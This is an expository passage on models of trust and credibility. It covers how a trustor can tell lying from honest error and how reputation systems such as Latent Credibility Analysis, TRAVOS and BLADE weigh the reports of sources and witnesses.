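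One of the 11 studies suggests that a trustor can learn from the kind of errors a source makes as well as from their number. Six- and seven-year-olds preferred someone whose errors were close to the truth, such as calling a tiger a lion, to someone whose errors were further from it, such as calling a tiger a clock. Younger children showed no preference. To model this, Eaves and Shafto used a network of word associations in which an ignorant source tends to guess something close to the correct word. An error close to the correct word therefore suggests honest ignorance, while one far from it suggests an intention to mislead.

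The model covers only simple deception, in which a knowledgeable but unhelpful source never gives the correct label. Shafto and colleagues note that people sometimes tell the truth in order to deceive. To cover such cases, the model would also have to include what the source thinks the listener will infer about the source.

### Latent credibility analysis

Children in most of these experiments could check a source against words they already knew, but someone comparing websites often has nothing to check against. *Latent Credibility Analysis* (Pasternack and Roth, 2013) covers questions on which sources disagree and exactly one answer is true, such as who wrote a particular book. It treats the true answer as a latent variable, which must be inferred because nobody observes it, and describes each source by the probability that it knows and tells the truth.

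The simplest Latent Credibility Analysis (LCA) model, SimpleLCA, has one parameter per source, H, the probability that a report is true. In GuessLCA, H is the probability that the source knows the truth and tells it. Otherwise the source guesses, and may be right by luck. MistakeLCA separates the source's intention to tell the truth (H) from its knowledge of the truth (D), but does not distinguish lies from mistakes when a report is false.

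| Version | Probability of the true report | Probability of a particular false report c |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleLCA | H | (1 − H)/(n − 1) |
| GuessLCA | H + (1 − H)g<sub>t</sub> | (1 − H)g<sub>c</sub> |
| MistakeLCA | HD | (1 − HD)e<sub>c</sub> |

Here n is the number of possible answers, g<sub>t</sub> is the probability that a guesser picks the true answer, g<sub>c</sub> is the probability that a guesser picks the false answer c, and e<sub>c</sub> is the share of errors in which the answer given is c.

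LieLCA gives each way of going wrong its own term. The source knows the truth with probability D. If it knows, it tells the truth with probability H and otherwise lies. If it does not know, it guesses. With l<sub>c</sub> as the share of lies that take the form c, the two probabilities are

$$P(\text{true report}) = HD + (1-D)\,g_t$$

$$P(\text{false report } c) = (1-H)\,D\,l_c + (1-D)\,g_c$$

Suppose a source has a D of 0.8 and an H of 0.9, and a question has four possible answers, with guesses and lies spread evenly. The source gives the true answer with probability 0.72 + 0.05, or 0.77, and each false answer with probability 0.027 + 0.05, or about 0.077. The same calculation applies in the four-label case, where setting D and H to 0.6 gives 0.46, the probability that the child's source was right.

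When guesses and lies are spread evenly, many pairs of H and D predict the same share of true reports. Pasternack and Roth's version can separate the two parameters because it assumes that guessers choose each answer in proportion to the number of sources giving it, so g<sub>t</sub> is the share of sources giving the true answer. Suppose that 90% of sources are right on half of the questions and 30% are right on the other half. An honest source that knows only 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will be right 92% of the time on the easier questions and 44% on the harder ones. A source that knows every answer but lies 32% of the time will give the true answer 68% of the time on both. Both sources have an overall accuracy of 68%, but only the guesser is more accurate on questions that more sources get right.

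### Fitting the parameters without an answer key

Pasternack and Roth estimate the true answers and the sources' parameters together, using a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation that alternates between the two:

1. Start with provisional values of H and D.
2. Use them to calculate the probability that each answer to each question is true.
3. Find the values of H and D that best explain the reports, weighting each possible truth by its probability from step 2 and taking account of any priors on H and D.
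4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

Suppose SimpleLCA is used to work out which of two authors, equally probable at the start, wrote a book. One bookseller, with an H of 0.9, names the first author, and two others, each with an H of 0.6, name the second. The odds in favour of the first author are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or four to one, which is a probability of 0.8. One good source therefore outweighs two mediocre ones. If the first bookseller's other two listings are true with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, its new H is the average of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.8. LieLCA can't use a simple average in step 3 and has to search for the best values, which took Pasternack and Roth up to about 200 times as long.

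The procedure also assumes that sources report independently, although booksellers may copy one another's listings. Pasternack and Roth leave copying between sources to later work.

### When a second parameter helps

Pasternack and Roth tested several forms of LieLCA, with a separate D for each source, a separate D for each question, or a single D for everything. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method found the true answer.

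| Method | Book authors | City populations | Stock predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.0 | 79.9 | 47.1 |
| SimpleLCA | 86.5 | 82.5 | 57.0 |
| GuessLCA | 89.1 | 83.6 | 56.3 |
| MistakeLCA, D for each question | 88.6 | 86.1 | 50.9 |
| LieLCA, single D | 89.6 | 81.4 | 57.9 |
| LieLCA, D for each question | 87.9 | 83.9 | 51.6 |
| LieLCA, D for each source | 90.8 | 82.9 | 53.4 |

For books, the data came from 894 websites, and Pasternack and Roth checked the results against 605 true claims taken from book covers. LieLCA with a D for each source did best, at 90.8%. They attribute this to the way online booksellers work. Some habitually abbreviate or omit authors' names, which gives them a low H, while others copy prevailing listings without checking them, which gives them a low D. But GuessLCA, which does not separate honesty from knowledge, reached 89.1%. The difference is smaller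 than the margin of error, which was more than two percentage points, so the book results support modelling guesses more strongly than they support modelling lies.

For stocks, the models had to judge whether a share would beat the market over the next 60 days, and they could also use the known outcomes of older predictions. The majority view among analysts was right only 47.1% of the time. LieLCA reached 57.9% with a single D, but only 53.4% with a separate D for each analyst and 51.6% with one for each stock. Pasternack and Roth attribute the drop to overfitting, in which a model with many parameters fits chance patterns in the data that do not recur. They expected no analyst to be especially good and no stock to be especially easy to predict, so the extra parameters had little real variation to capture.

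More data does not always make up for wrong assumptions. In a test on artificial data that followed SimpleLCA's rules, Pasternack and Roth gave the other versions randomly chosen assumptions about how sources guess, err and lie. As the number of reports per source rose from 3 to 20, SimpleLCA's accuracy rose from 79.9 to 99.5%. The accuracy of MistakeLCA with a D for each question fell from 70.5 to 56.6%, because it increasingly attributed false reports to the difficulty of the questions and so relied more on its wrong assumptions about mistakes. LieLCA with a single D still reached 99.3%.

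### A "lie" without intent

Pasternack and Roth warn that they use the word "lie" more broadly than usual. In LieLCA, a lie is any false report that the model attributes to a source that knows the truth, whether or not the source meant to deceive. Their example is Wikipedia editors who enter city populations. An editor may accurately record the population of each greater metropolitan area, while the census figures used as the reference count only people within the city limits. The editor's figures are false by that standard, and too consistently false to look like guesses, so the model counts them as lies even though the editor believes them.

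H therefore estimates honesty only if nothing but dishonesty makes an informed source consistently wrong. A different definition of the question, a house style for authors' names or an instrument with a swapped scale would lower H just as much. Such errors can still be useful once a trustor understands them. For example, the metropolitan figure can never be smaller than the figure for the city alone, so an editor's entry sets an upper limit on the census figure. The trustor can use the entry this way without deciding whether the editor is honest, but it would need to decide before relying on the editor for anything else.

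### Dividing the blame for a bad report

*Trusting the messenger because of the message* (Paglieri, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 2014) proposes that a trustor should use the quality of each report to update its trust in the source, and should divide this update between competence and sincerity. In this framework, the size and division of the update depend on how much the information reduces uncertainty and on social comparison.

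Comparing a source with others helps show whether it erred because it is unreliable or because the question was hard. Forecaster A's failure to predict a heatwave is weak evidence against A if every other forecaster missed it too, and much stronger evidence if they all predicted it. Even then, A may have been either mistaken or lying.

The rules from the four-label case show how unequal the division can be. The table gives a trustor's estimates before and after one false report, assuming the source's traits are fixed.

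| Competence before | Honesty before | Competence after | Honesty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

A wrong answer mostly lowers the trustor's estimate of whichever trait it already doubted more. If a trusted friend gives a wrong answer, the trustor concludes that the friend did not know, but if the same answer comes from a recognised expert with something to sell, it concludes that the expert lied. Both conclusions depend heavily on the earlier estimates, so a trustor that wrongly assumes a source is honest will attribute the source's lies to ignorance.

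A trustor can also separate doubts about honesty from doubts about competence without using numbers. *A Socio-Cognitive Model of Trust using Argumentation Theory*, by Villata, Boella and colleagues, represents a source's claim in two parts, that the source believes the claim and that this belief supports the claim. In the paper's example of a trial, a witness says that a colleague could not have been on holiday because of his contract. One objector replies that the witness does not believe this, which attacks the first part. Another replies that the witness knows nothing about such contracts, which attacks the second. If enough objections to a source's claims succeed, the source no longer counts as trustworthy.

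Paglieri and colleagues assess competence separately for each subject, so how a trustor divides blame between incompetence and dishonesty also affects how much it trusts the source on other subjects. Suppose a trustor starts with estimates of 0.6 for a source's honesty and for its competence on both weather and taxes, and the source then gives a false weather report. Each question has four possible answers, and competence on one subject is unrelated to competence on the other. The probability that the next weather report will be true falls from 0.46 to 0.14. The probability for the next tax report falls from 0.46 to 0.30, entirely because the trustor now has less confidence in the source's honesty.

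## Why a record of errors may not separate mistakes from lies

When a trustor divides the blame for one false report between incompetence and dishonesty, the result depends largely on its earlier estimates. A longer record normally corrects a bad starting estimate, as it does in the beta model. But it may not do so when the questions are yes-or-no, because an ignorant source and a dishonest one can produce the same record.

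As in LieLCA, let D be the probability that a source knows the answer and H the probability that it then tells the truth. With two possible answers and even guessing, the probability of a true report becomes

$$HD + \frac{1-D}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + D\left(H - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

An honest source that knows 40% of the answers and guesses right on half of the rest is right 70% of the time. A source that knows every answer but lies 30% of the time is also right 70% of the time. Each right or wrong answer is equally probable from either source, so even ten thousand reports leave the odds between the two unchanged. Other combinations give the same rate, such as a source that knows half the answers (D = 0.5) and reports honestly 90% of the time (H = 0.9).

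The record still narrows the possible explanations. A source that is right 70% of the time must know at least 40% of the answers, and must tell the truth at least 70% of the time when it knows. A source that is right less than half the time must have information that it reports wrongly, either by lying or through some fault like a swapped scale, because honest guessing alone would make it right half the time.

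### Comparing cases with and without a motive

The trustor can start to distinguish two sources with the same overall accuracy if it knows when a source would gain from lying. Suppose the informed source gains from misleading the trustor in half of all cases, and lies only in those cases, 60% of the time. It is right 100% of the time when it has no motive to lie and 40% of the time when it does. The honest source is right 70% of the time either way. The last column of the table shows how each result changes the odds that the source is the informed liar.

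| Result | Probability from the informed liar | Probability from the honest source | Odds of the liar multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| True report, no motive | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| False report, no motive | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| True report, motive | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| False report, motive | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |

If the trustor starts with even odds, one error made with a motive to lie raises the probability that the source is a liar to 67%. One error made without a motive would rule out a liar who never made honest mistakes, but even well-informed sources make them occasionally. If the liar makes them 2% of the time, an error without a motive divides the odds that the source is a liar by 15.

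Suppose a source makes twenty reports, ten with a motive to lie and ten without. It is right in all ten cases without a motive and in four of the ten with one. These results multiply the odds that the source is a liar rather than incompetent by about 240. A trustor that recorded only "14 right out of 20" would have learned nothing about which it was.

A trustor can't detect lying by comparing a source's accuracy with and without a motive to lie if the questions that give it a motive are also harder. Suppose an honest source answering yes-or-no questions knows every easy answer and a fifth of the hard ones, and guesses the rest. It will be right on 100% of the easy questions and about 60% of the hard ones. A source that knows every answer but lies on 40% of the hard questions, where it has a motive, will have the same record. To help tell the two apart, the trustor can check how sources with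 no stake did on the same questions. It can also offer a bonus for accuracy on randomly chosen questions, so that the incentive doesn't depend on difficulty, but the bonus may also make an honest source more accurate by making it try harder.

### Other evidence that breaks the tie

Proof that the source had looked settles the value of D for that question. Suppose the trustor asks whether a delivery has arrived, and the access log shows that the source opened the arrivals list a minute earlier. Ignorance can no longer explain a false answer, so the source either lied or misread the list. Other evidence about how a source arrived at its answer is less decisive. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, use response times to help separate honest answers from faked ones. In one study they cite, test-takers thought aloud, and some answered honestly, some answered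 as an ideal applicant would, and some did both. Another identified 35 distinct ways of faking, so no single pattern of response times is likely to reveal them all.

Errors that mostly favour one party can be a sign of lying. Suppose an art expert working for a seller makes ten errors, and nine favour the seller. If an honest expert's errors favour the seller half the time, and a liar's do so 95% of the time, this record multiplies the odds that the expert is lying by about 32. When there are more than two possible answers, it also helps to look at which wrong answers the expert gives, since honest mistakes tend to be close to the truth.

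Errors in one direction can also come from a thermometer that reads high, or from a doctor who reports cancer when in doubt because missing it would be worse. One test is to see whether the errors change when the source's interest changes. The thermometer will read high whoever profits, but an expert who lies to overvalue paintings for a seller should start to undervalue them when working for a buyer. An expert who sincerely adopts each client's view might do the same, so the test detects the influence of an interest without proving that the expert lied.

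Comparing accuracy across subjects helps separate mistakes from lies because competence varies more by subject than honesty does. The most useful subjects are those on which the source certainly knows the answer, because there the share of true reports equals H. Suppose a forecaster's reports are right 70% of the time about yesterday's temperature, which it has on file, and 60% of the time about tomorrow's wind. If H is 0.7 for both, the formula gives a D of 0.5 for wind. A trustor that assumed honesty would have estimated 0.2. However, a liar has most reason to tell the truth where the trustor can easily check, so this method may make it look more honest than it is.

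The trustor can also compare what a source tells different audiences, which does not require knowing the truth. If a forecaster knows every answer but lies to its customers on 30% of questions and never to its owner, the two sets of answers will conflict 30% of the time. The honest source with a D of 0.4 will produce the same rate if it makes a fresh guess each time someone asks, since it guesses on 60% of questions and two guesses differ half the time. The trustor can tell the two sources apart by asking each question twice as a customer, because the guesser will still contradict itself 30% of the time, while the liar will give the same answer both times if it sticks to its story.

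A source that expects its audiences to compare what they hear can tell them all the same lie. Telling them different things is risky over a long period. *Le Bureau des Légendes* models a double agent who serves two rival intelligence agencies. The arrangement lasts only while both agencies' beliefs stay within a range where each wants to continue it. In the model, it always collapses eventually, partly because the agencies keep updating their beliefs.

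### Telling the truth in order to be believed

These tests treat the source's behaviour as fixed, but a source that knows how the trustor judges it can choose when to tell the truth and when to lie. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a trustor who is uncertain about a source's motives. The source becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and at some point it may benefit from using that credibility to deceive the trustor.

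In a simplified example, a buyer consults an expert about a €1,000 painting and then about a €5,000 one. The expert is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains the price of a painting if the buyer relies on a lie about it and nothing otherwise. The buyer thinks there is a two in three chance that the expert is a friend, and relies on a report only if it is at least 80% likely to be true. She learns the truth about the first painting before asking about the second, and never again listens to an expert who has lied. An enemy has no reason to be truthful about the second painting, because no later deal depends on it.

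If enemies always told the truth about the first painting, a true report would be no evidence of friendship. The buyer would still think it 67% likely that the adviser is a friend, so she would ignore the advice about the second painting, and an enemy would gain nothing by waiting. If enemies always lied about the first painting, a true report would prove friendship. The buyer would then rely on the second report, so an enemy would do better to tell the truth first and wait for the €5,000.

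The stable outcome lies in between, with enemies lying about the first painting half the time. A true report then raises the probability that the expert is a friend from 67% to 80%. At 80% the buyer is just willing to rely on the expert, and she does so one time in five. An enemy who waits to lie then gains €1,000 on average, the same as one who lies at once.

A true report is therefore evidence of friendship only to the extent that an enemy would have lied in the same position. The stakes also matter, which is why Sobel's credible source must provide information that is valuable as well as accurate. If the first painting cost only €50, an enemy would lose almost nothing by telling the truth about it, and in the stable outcome the buyer would rely on the second report only one time in a hundred.

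### Honest mistakes as cover

In Sobel's model, one lie exposes an enemy because a friend is never wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to sources whose private information is unreliable, such as company insiders. Honest insiders sometimes make mistakes, so a manipulator's lies look like honest mistakes.

Suppose an insider's information is right 80% of the time. An honest insider's reports are then wrong 20% of the time. A manipulator that lies in a tenth of its reports is wrong 26% of the time, because a lie turns out true when the manipulator's own information is false. Each error therefore multiplies the odds that the insider is a manipulator by 1.3, and four correct reports more than cancel that increase. A trustor that starts with even odds would typically need about 285 reports from a manipulator to reach odds of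 twenty to one that it is one, and by then it would have told about 28 lies. The manipulator can also save its lies for the days when the most money is at stake, and stop lying for a while when it comes under suspicion.

Bénabou and Laroque conclude that an insider can manipulate a market repeatedly without being fully found out. They suggest that restrictions on insiders' trading may be necessary where truthfulness is hard to verify. Such rules remove the motive to lie, so they can work even if nobody learns which false statements were lies.

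*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models an agent that announces what it will do before it acts, when some actions may turn out to be impossible. An honest agent keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunist does whatever suits it. Others see only whether the agent kept its word, so a broken promise may mean that the agent was dishonest or that it couldn't do what it announced.

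### Wanting to look competent

A source may distort its reports even if it gains nothing from what the trustor decides. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses an expert who cares only about seeming well informed. The expert receives a private signal about the world and makes a report, which an evaluator later compares with what happened. More able experts receive more accurate signals, so a correct report improves the expert's reputation and an error damages it.

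In the simplest version there are two possible states of the world and two signals, and the expert does not know its own ability. If t is the expert's average ability on a scale from 0 to 1, its signal is right with probability (1 + t)/2. Let q be the probability of one of the states, such as a hot day, before anyone sees a signal. Honest reporting can be stable only if

$$\frac{1-t}{2} \leq q \leq \frac{1+t}{2}$$

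Outside this range the prior outweighs the signal. Suppose a forecaster's signal is right 70% of the time, so t is 0.4 and the range is 30 to 70%. In a season when only 10% of days are hot, a signal of heat raises the probability of heat to 21%. The forecaster is still more likely to look right if it forecasts cool weather, so it always does, and customers learn nothing from the forecast.

The forecaster's customers may lose money because they don't see its signals. The vaccine warehouse pays €100 for extra power and loses €2,000 if it runs short on a hot day, so it should buy whenever the chance of heat exceeds 5%. That chance is 21% after a signal of heat and 4.5% after a signal of cool weather. If the warehouse had access to the signals, it could buy only after a signal of heat and cut its average cost from €100 to €94 a day. The forecaster is not lying, because it does expect a cool day.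 In Demolombe's terms, it fails in cooperativity because it withholds evidence that its customers could use.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is almost never stable when signals lie on a continuous scale. Suppose everyone expects 20°C and the forecaster's instruments point to 35°C. If customers take reports at face value, a report of 35°C will probably turn out too high and look like the product of a poor instrument, so the forecaster shades it towards 20°C. Customers who expect shading cannot recover the exact signal, so the forecaster can convey only a coarser message, such as "warmer than usual". In their companion paper, *Professional Advice* (2006), experts can convey at most two such messages, evaluators never fully learn how able the experts are, and experts begin to copy one another. Experts who know their own ability instead exaggerate when evaluators expect them to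 report their best estimates, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme views.

This motive makes cases harder to compare, because an expert nearly always wants to look competent and the trustor has few cases where the motive is absent. A direct test would check whether the expert's private information predicts events better than its reports do, but outsiders seldom have that information. Experimenters can supply it. In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2023), by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reporters received private information and made reports to evaluators, who judged how well informed the reporters were. Misreporting was common even where the theory allows honesty to be stable. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. Evaluators had difficulty learning what the reporters were doing.

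The wish to look competent also discourages experts from admitting ignorance. In the model proposed in *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018), checking answers against the facts is never enough to make experts say "I don't know", because a guess may turn out right, whereas the admission makes the expert look incompetent. Experts can become willing to admit uncertainty if the trustor can find out afterwards whether anyone could have answered the question, since an expert who confidently answers an unanswerable question then risks exposure.

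### What to do with each kind of bad source

On a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, a trustor can believe the opposite of what a liar reports whenever its reports are usually false, as with the instrument with the swapped scale. When the informed liar has a motive to lie, 40% of its reports are true, so the opposite is true 60% of the time. A trustor that believes this liar when it has no motive and reverses its reports when it has one will be right 80% of the time, compared with only 70% for a trustor that believes the honest source with a D of 0.4.

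The trustor may be unsure which of the two sources it has. If it considers them equally likely, a report made when the source has a motive to lie has a 55% chance of being true, and the trustor should lean slightly towards believing it. After one error in such a report, the chance that the next one is true falls to 50%, so it gives no information. After a second error, the chance falls to 46%, and the trustor should lean slightly towards believing the opposite.

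Believing the opposite of what a known liar says works less well when there are many possible answers. If the liar names one of twenty painters, the trustor can rule out that name but still has nineteen left. A liar that knows its reports will be reversed can also mislead the trustor by telling the truth. In the Chinese novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the strategist Kongming lights fires along the road where his troops lie in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and runs into the ambush. If both sides keep adjusting, the liar ends up telling the truth half the time, and its reports carry no information. Reversing reports is therefore safest with sources that cannot adapt, such as a faulty instrument or a program with fixed rules.

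A trustor should ignore a source that answers at random, because following it can be worse than having no source. If 90% of days are cool, a trustor that always expects cool weather is right 90% of the time, but one that follows a coin toss is right only half the time. However, a source that is right half the time may not be answering at random. It may know every answer and lie whenever it has a motive, if it has one in half the cases. A trustor that knows which cases those are can learn the answer to every question from this source. Before dismissing a source with a 50% record, a trustor should separate the cases by motive, subject and audience, and check whether the record stays at 50% in each group.

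A trustor can also punish a source for lying by ignoring it, but this threat is hard to keep when the trustor has nobody else to ask. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated advice from a sole expert. After a lie, both sides have reason to renegotiate, because they would rather cooperate again than go through with the punishment. An expert who foresees this has less to fear from lying. The paper proves that the trustor always does worse, by a definite margin, when such renegotiation is possible than it could by committing to the punishment. A second source, even a mediocre one, can make the threat more credible, because the trustor then loses less by ignoring the first.

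## Relying on what other agents say about a source

A trustor with a second source can drop a dishonest one, but it may know nothing about the replacement. Suppose the buying program could replace forecaster B with C, which it has never used. It can ask witnesses, which are agents that report on the trustworthiness of another agent. For example, the buying programs of a bakery and a dairy may have used C for months. A witness can fail in the same two ways as any other source. The bakery's program may be mistaken about C, or it may lie.

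### Doing a job and judging others who do it

People sometimes trust a recommendation because the person who makes it is good at something else. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Transitivity in Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts a doctor's medical skill and knows that the doctor trusts a certain mechanic. The doctor's trust is a reason to use the mechanic only if the doctor is also a good judge of mechanics.

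An agent can be good at a job but unreliable about others who do the same job, and the reverse is also possible. Forecaster A may predict the weather well but know nothing about C's record, or it may compete with C for customers and have a reason to understate C's accuracy. The bakery's program can't forecast at all, but if it has checked C's forecasts against a thermometer every day for a year, it can judge C's accuracy very well. The buying program therefore needs separate estimates for A's forecasts and A's recommendations, and a high value for one does not justify a high value for the other.

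### Adding up the reports

In the beta model, which counts true and false reports, the simplest way to use witnesses is to add their counts to the trustor's own. If the bakery reports that C was right 18 times and wrong twice, and the dairy reports 8 and 2, the expectation for C is 27/32, or 0.84. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) states two conditions under which this sum is as good as first-hand experience. C must behave the same way towards all its customers, and the witnesses must report what they saw accurately and truthfully. Witnesses must also agree with the trustor on what counts as a success.

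If an agent simply adds up the evidence that witnesses report, a witness can gain influence by inventing evidence. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, about 800 observations give an agent an expectation of 0.66. A single opinion that claims about 10,000 more observations, half of them failures, lowers it to 0.51.

One defence, used in an extension of Jøsang and Ismail's rating system, is to discard opinions that differ a lot from the average. This works only if most witnesses are accurate. Teacy and colleagues point out that when no witness has ever dealt with an agent, only those with an incentive to lie will offer an opinion.

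### TRAVOS: checking opinions against outcomes

TRAVOS judges each witness by what happened after its earlier opinions. The buying program would use it as follows:

1. Work out how confident it is in its own estimate of C, meaning the probability that C's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of that estimate. If this is high enough, it asks nobody.
2. Otherwise, turn each witness's counts into an expectation. The bakery's 18 and 2 give 19/22, or 0.86.
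3. Find which of five equal ranges this falls into. Here it is the range from 0.8 to 1.
4. Look up every earlier occasion when the bakery gave an opinion in that range, about any forecaster, and count how often the forecaster then proved right.
5. Form a beta distribution from these counts and calculate how much of it lies within the range. This share, ρ (rho), is the estimated probability that the bakery's opinion is accurate.
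6. Shrink the opinion towards complete ignorance, using ρ.
7. Convert the result back into counts and add them to the others.

If E is the opinion's expectation and σ (sigma) its standard deviation, step 6 replaces them with

$$\bar{E} = 0.5 + \rho\,(E-0.5), \qquad \bar{\sigma} = 0.29 + \rho\,(\sigma-0.29)$$

where 0.5 and 0.29 are the values for a uniform distribution. The table shows what the bakery's 18 successes and 2 failures are worth, depending on its record.

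| Outcomes after the bakery's earlier opinions in this range | ρ | Successes counted | Failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.68 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| No record | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 right, 5 wrong | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The bakery's twenty observations count as only about six, even with its good record over ten outcomes. Twenty observations from an unknown witness count as about one, so such a witness gains little by inventing 10,000 observations.

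Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 witnesses. Some witnesses were accurate, some added random noise, and some lied by reporting one minus the true rate. When some or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS was always at least as accurate as the method that discards unusual opinions, and it improved as the trustor gained experience of the witnesses. When all twenty lied, both methods did worse than a trustor that gave every provider a score of 0.5. When half lied and the trustor had only ten earlier dealings with each witness, it could also do worse by using their reports than by relying on its own experience alone, but this effect disappeared at twenty dealings.

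The ranges in step 3 can lead TRAVOS to give witnesses the wrong weight. It will eventually give no weight to a witness whose opinions are always 0.81 when the truth is 0.79, because the outcomes fall just outside the witness's range. It can also give full weight to a useless witness. Suppose half of all sellers deliver 90% of orders, half deliver 10%, and a witness gives every seller a score of 0.5. Half of the orders placed after its opinions will arrive, so TRAVOS will rate these opinions as accurate even though they never help to tell a good seller from a bad one.

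TRAVOS also does not model why a witness is wrong. The witness may be lying, or the provider may treat it differently from the trustor. An extension by Patel (2007), in *A Trust and Reputation Model for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations*, learns whether a witness competes with the agent it describes, cooperates with it or depends on it, and adjusts the witness's opinion accordingly. The extension was more accurate than plain TRAVOS when most witnesses were biased. In other tests, plain TRAVOS became more accurate than the extension as the trustor gained experience of the witnesses. Knowledge of motives is therefore most useful when the trustor has little experience of the witnesses or when bias is common.

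### BLADE: learning what a rating means

A witness that always reports the opposite of the truth is as informative as an honest one, but TRAVOS reduces its opinions to almost nothing. BLADE, a model proposed by Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006), in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, keeps this information by learning how each witness's ratings relate to quality:

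1. The trustor learns from its own dealings how some sources behave, for example how often a seller delivers on time.
2. It asks a witness to rate those same sources. For each level of quality, it counts how often the witness gives each rating.
3. When the witness rates an unfamiliar source, the trustor uses Bayes' rule to work back from the rating to the quality.

As a simplified example, suppose the buying program already knows 18 good forecasters and 18 poor ones, and asks three witnesses whether they are satisfied with each. It then asks the witnesses about C, which it considers equally likely to be good or poor.

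| Witness | Satisfied with good forecasters | Satisfied with poor forecasters | Probability that C is good if the witness is satisfied | Probability that C is good if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 7 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Random | 9 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Deceptive | 1 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With a uniform prior, the harsh witness has an 8/20 chance of being satisfied with a good forecaster and a 1/20 chance of being satisfied with a poor one. A satisfied rating from this witness therefore multiplies the odds that C is good by eight. The same rating from the random witness leaves the odds unchanged, and from the deceptive witness it strongly suggests that C is poor. The harsh witness's complaints are much less informative than its praise, because it complains about most good forecasters too.

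Regan and colleagues compared BLADE with TRAVOS and the method that discards unusual opinions. Their simulated buyer knew 11 sellers from experience and had to judge 11 others from the opinions of 20 witnesses. As the share of deceptive witnesses rose, the errors of the other two methods grew, while BLADE's did not change. When the witnesses were noisy instead, all three methods did about equally badly. The deception test was easy for BLADE because every deceptive witness reversed every rating. A witness that is honest about every seller except its partner would gain the trustor's confidence and then mislead the trustor about that partner. Regan and colleagues expect other witnesses to outweigh such a witness, but this will happen only if there are enough of them.

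BLADE can use a witness's reports without determining whether the witness is lying. A witness that reports being satisfied with late deliveries may be deceiving its competitors, or it may care only about the condition of the goods, which happens to be better when they arrive late. Either way, its reported satisfaction indicates lateness as long as the witness's motives and the sellers' habits stay the same.

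### Updating trust in a witness

In larger networks, a witness that has never used C can name another that has. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, call both kinds referrers and treat a referral as a service like any other, which the trustor can rate once it has tried the source for itself. A referral is rarely just right or wrong, so they score its accuracy, q, from 0 to 1:

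$$q = 1-\sqrt{(\alpha-\mu)^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here α is the success rate the trustor observed, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the beta distribution that represents the referral. The trustor then discounts the referrer's old counts of good and bad referrals, and adds wq to the good count and w(1 − q) to the bad count. The weight w is high only if both the referral and the trustor's own experience are based on plenty of evidence.

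Suppose a trustor has had 1,000 dealings with a source, 800 of them successful, and the referrer had reported 19 successes and 6 failures, a rate of 76%. Then q is 0.90, and the referrer's record gains 0.53 of a good referral and 0.06 of a bad one. An earlier method by the same researchers added 0.06 of a good referral and 0.58 of a bad one. That method compared how well 76% and 80% fit the trustor's own data, and with 1,000 observations even a small difference between the rates looks decisive.

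Wang and colleagues also want to penalise referrers that exaggerate their evidence, and report that in a simulation their method lowered trust in a referrer that began exaggerating. But under their formula, exaggeration can raise a referrer's accuracy score. If the true success rate is 80%, a referrer that honestly reports 4 successes and 1 failure scores 0.82, while one that saw the same five dealings but claims 40 successes and 10 failures scores 0.94. Exaggeration lowers the score only when the reported rate is far enough from the true one.

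The same method can set how quickly the trustor forgets old experience, so no one has to choose a forgetting factor in advance. The trustor treats its own past record of a source as if it were another referrer. The better that record predicts the source's recent behaviour, the more weight the trustor gives it.

### Why trust does not simply pass along a chain

A relation is transitive if, like "taller than", it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Trust need not be transitive, so a trustor can trust a witness without trusting everyone the witness trusts. One reason is that doing a job takes different abilities from judging how well others do it.

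Competence carries over from one customer to the next more easily than willingness. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a source may serve a witness well out of friendship, gratitude or obligation, none of which extends to the trustor. If the source serves the witness only for money, the trustor can expect the same service if it pays. Being trusted can also make a source try harder, and it may not try as hard for a stranger.

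Agents also differ in how accurate a source must be before they rely on it. The bakery may rely on a forecaster that is right 60% of the time because its mistakes do little harm, while the vaccine warehouse needs 95%. Knowing that the bakery trusts C is therefore of little use to the warehouse, which should instead ask for the bakery's counts of C's right and wrong forecasts.

In many models, trust weakens as it passes along a chain. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, the trustor multiplies the witness's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the witness, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. Suppose the buying program's belief in the bakery is 0.7, and the bakery's opinion of C is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. The program's opinion of C is then 0.56 belief, 0.07 disbelief and 0.37 uncertainty. If the bakery instead got that opinion from another witness, in which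 its belief is also 0.7, the program's uncertainty rises to 0.56. This rule is cautious, but *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* argues that all such formulas are ad hoc, because nothing in the world determines how human trust in recommendations should translate into mathematics.

### When truth survives the chain

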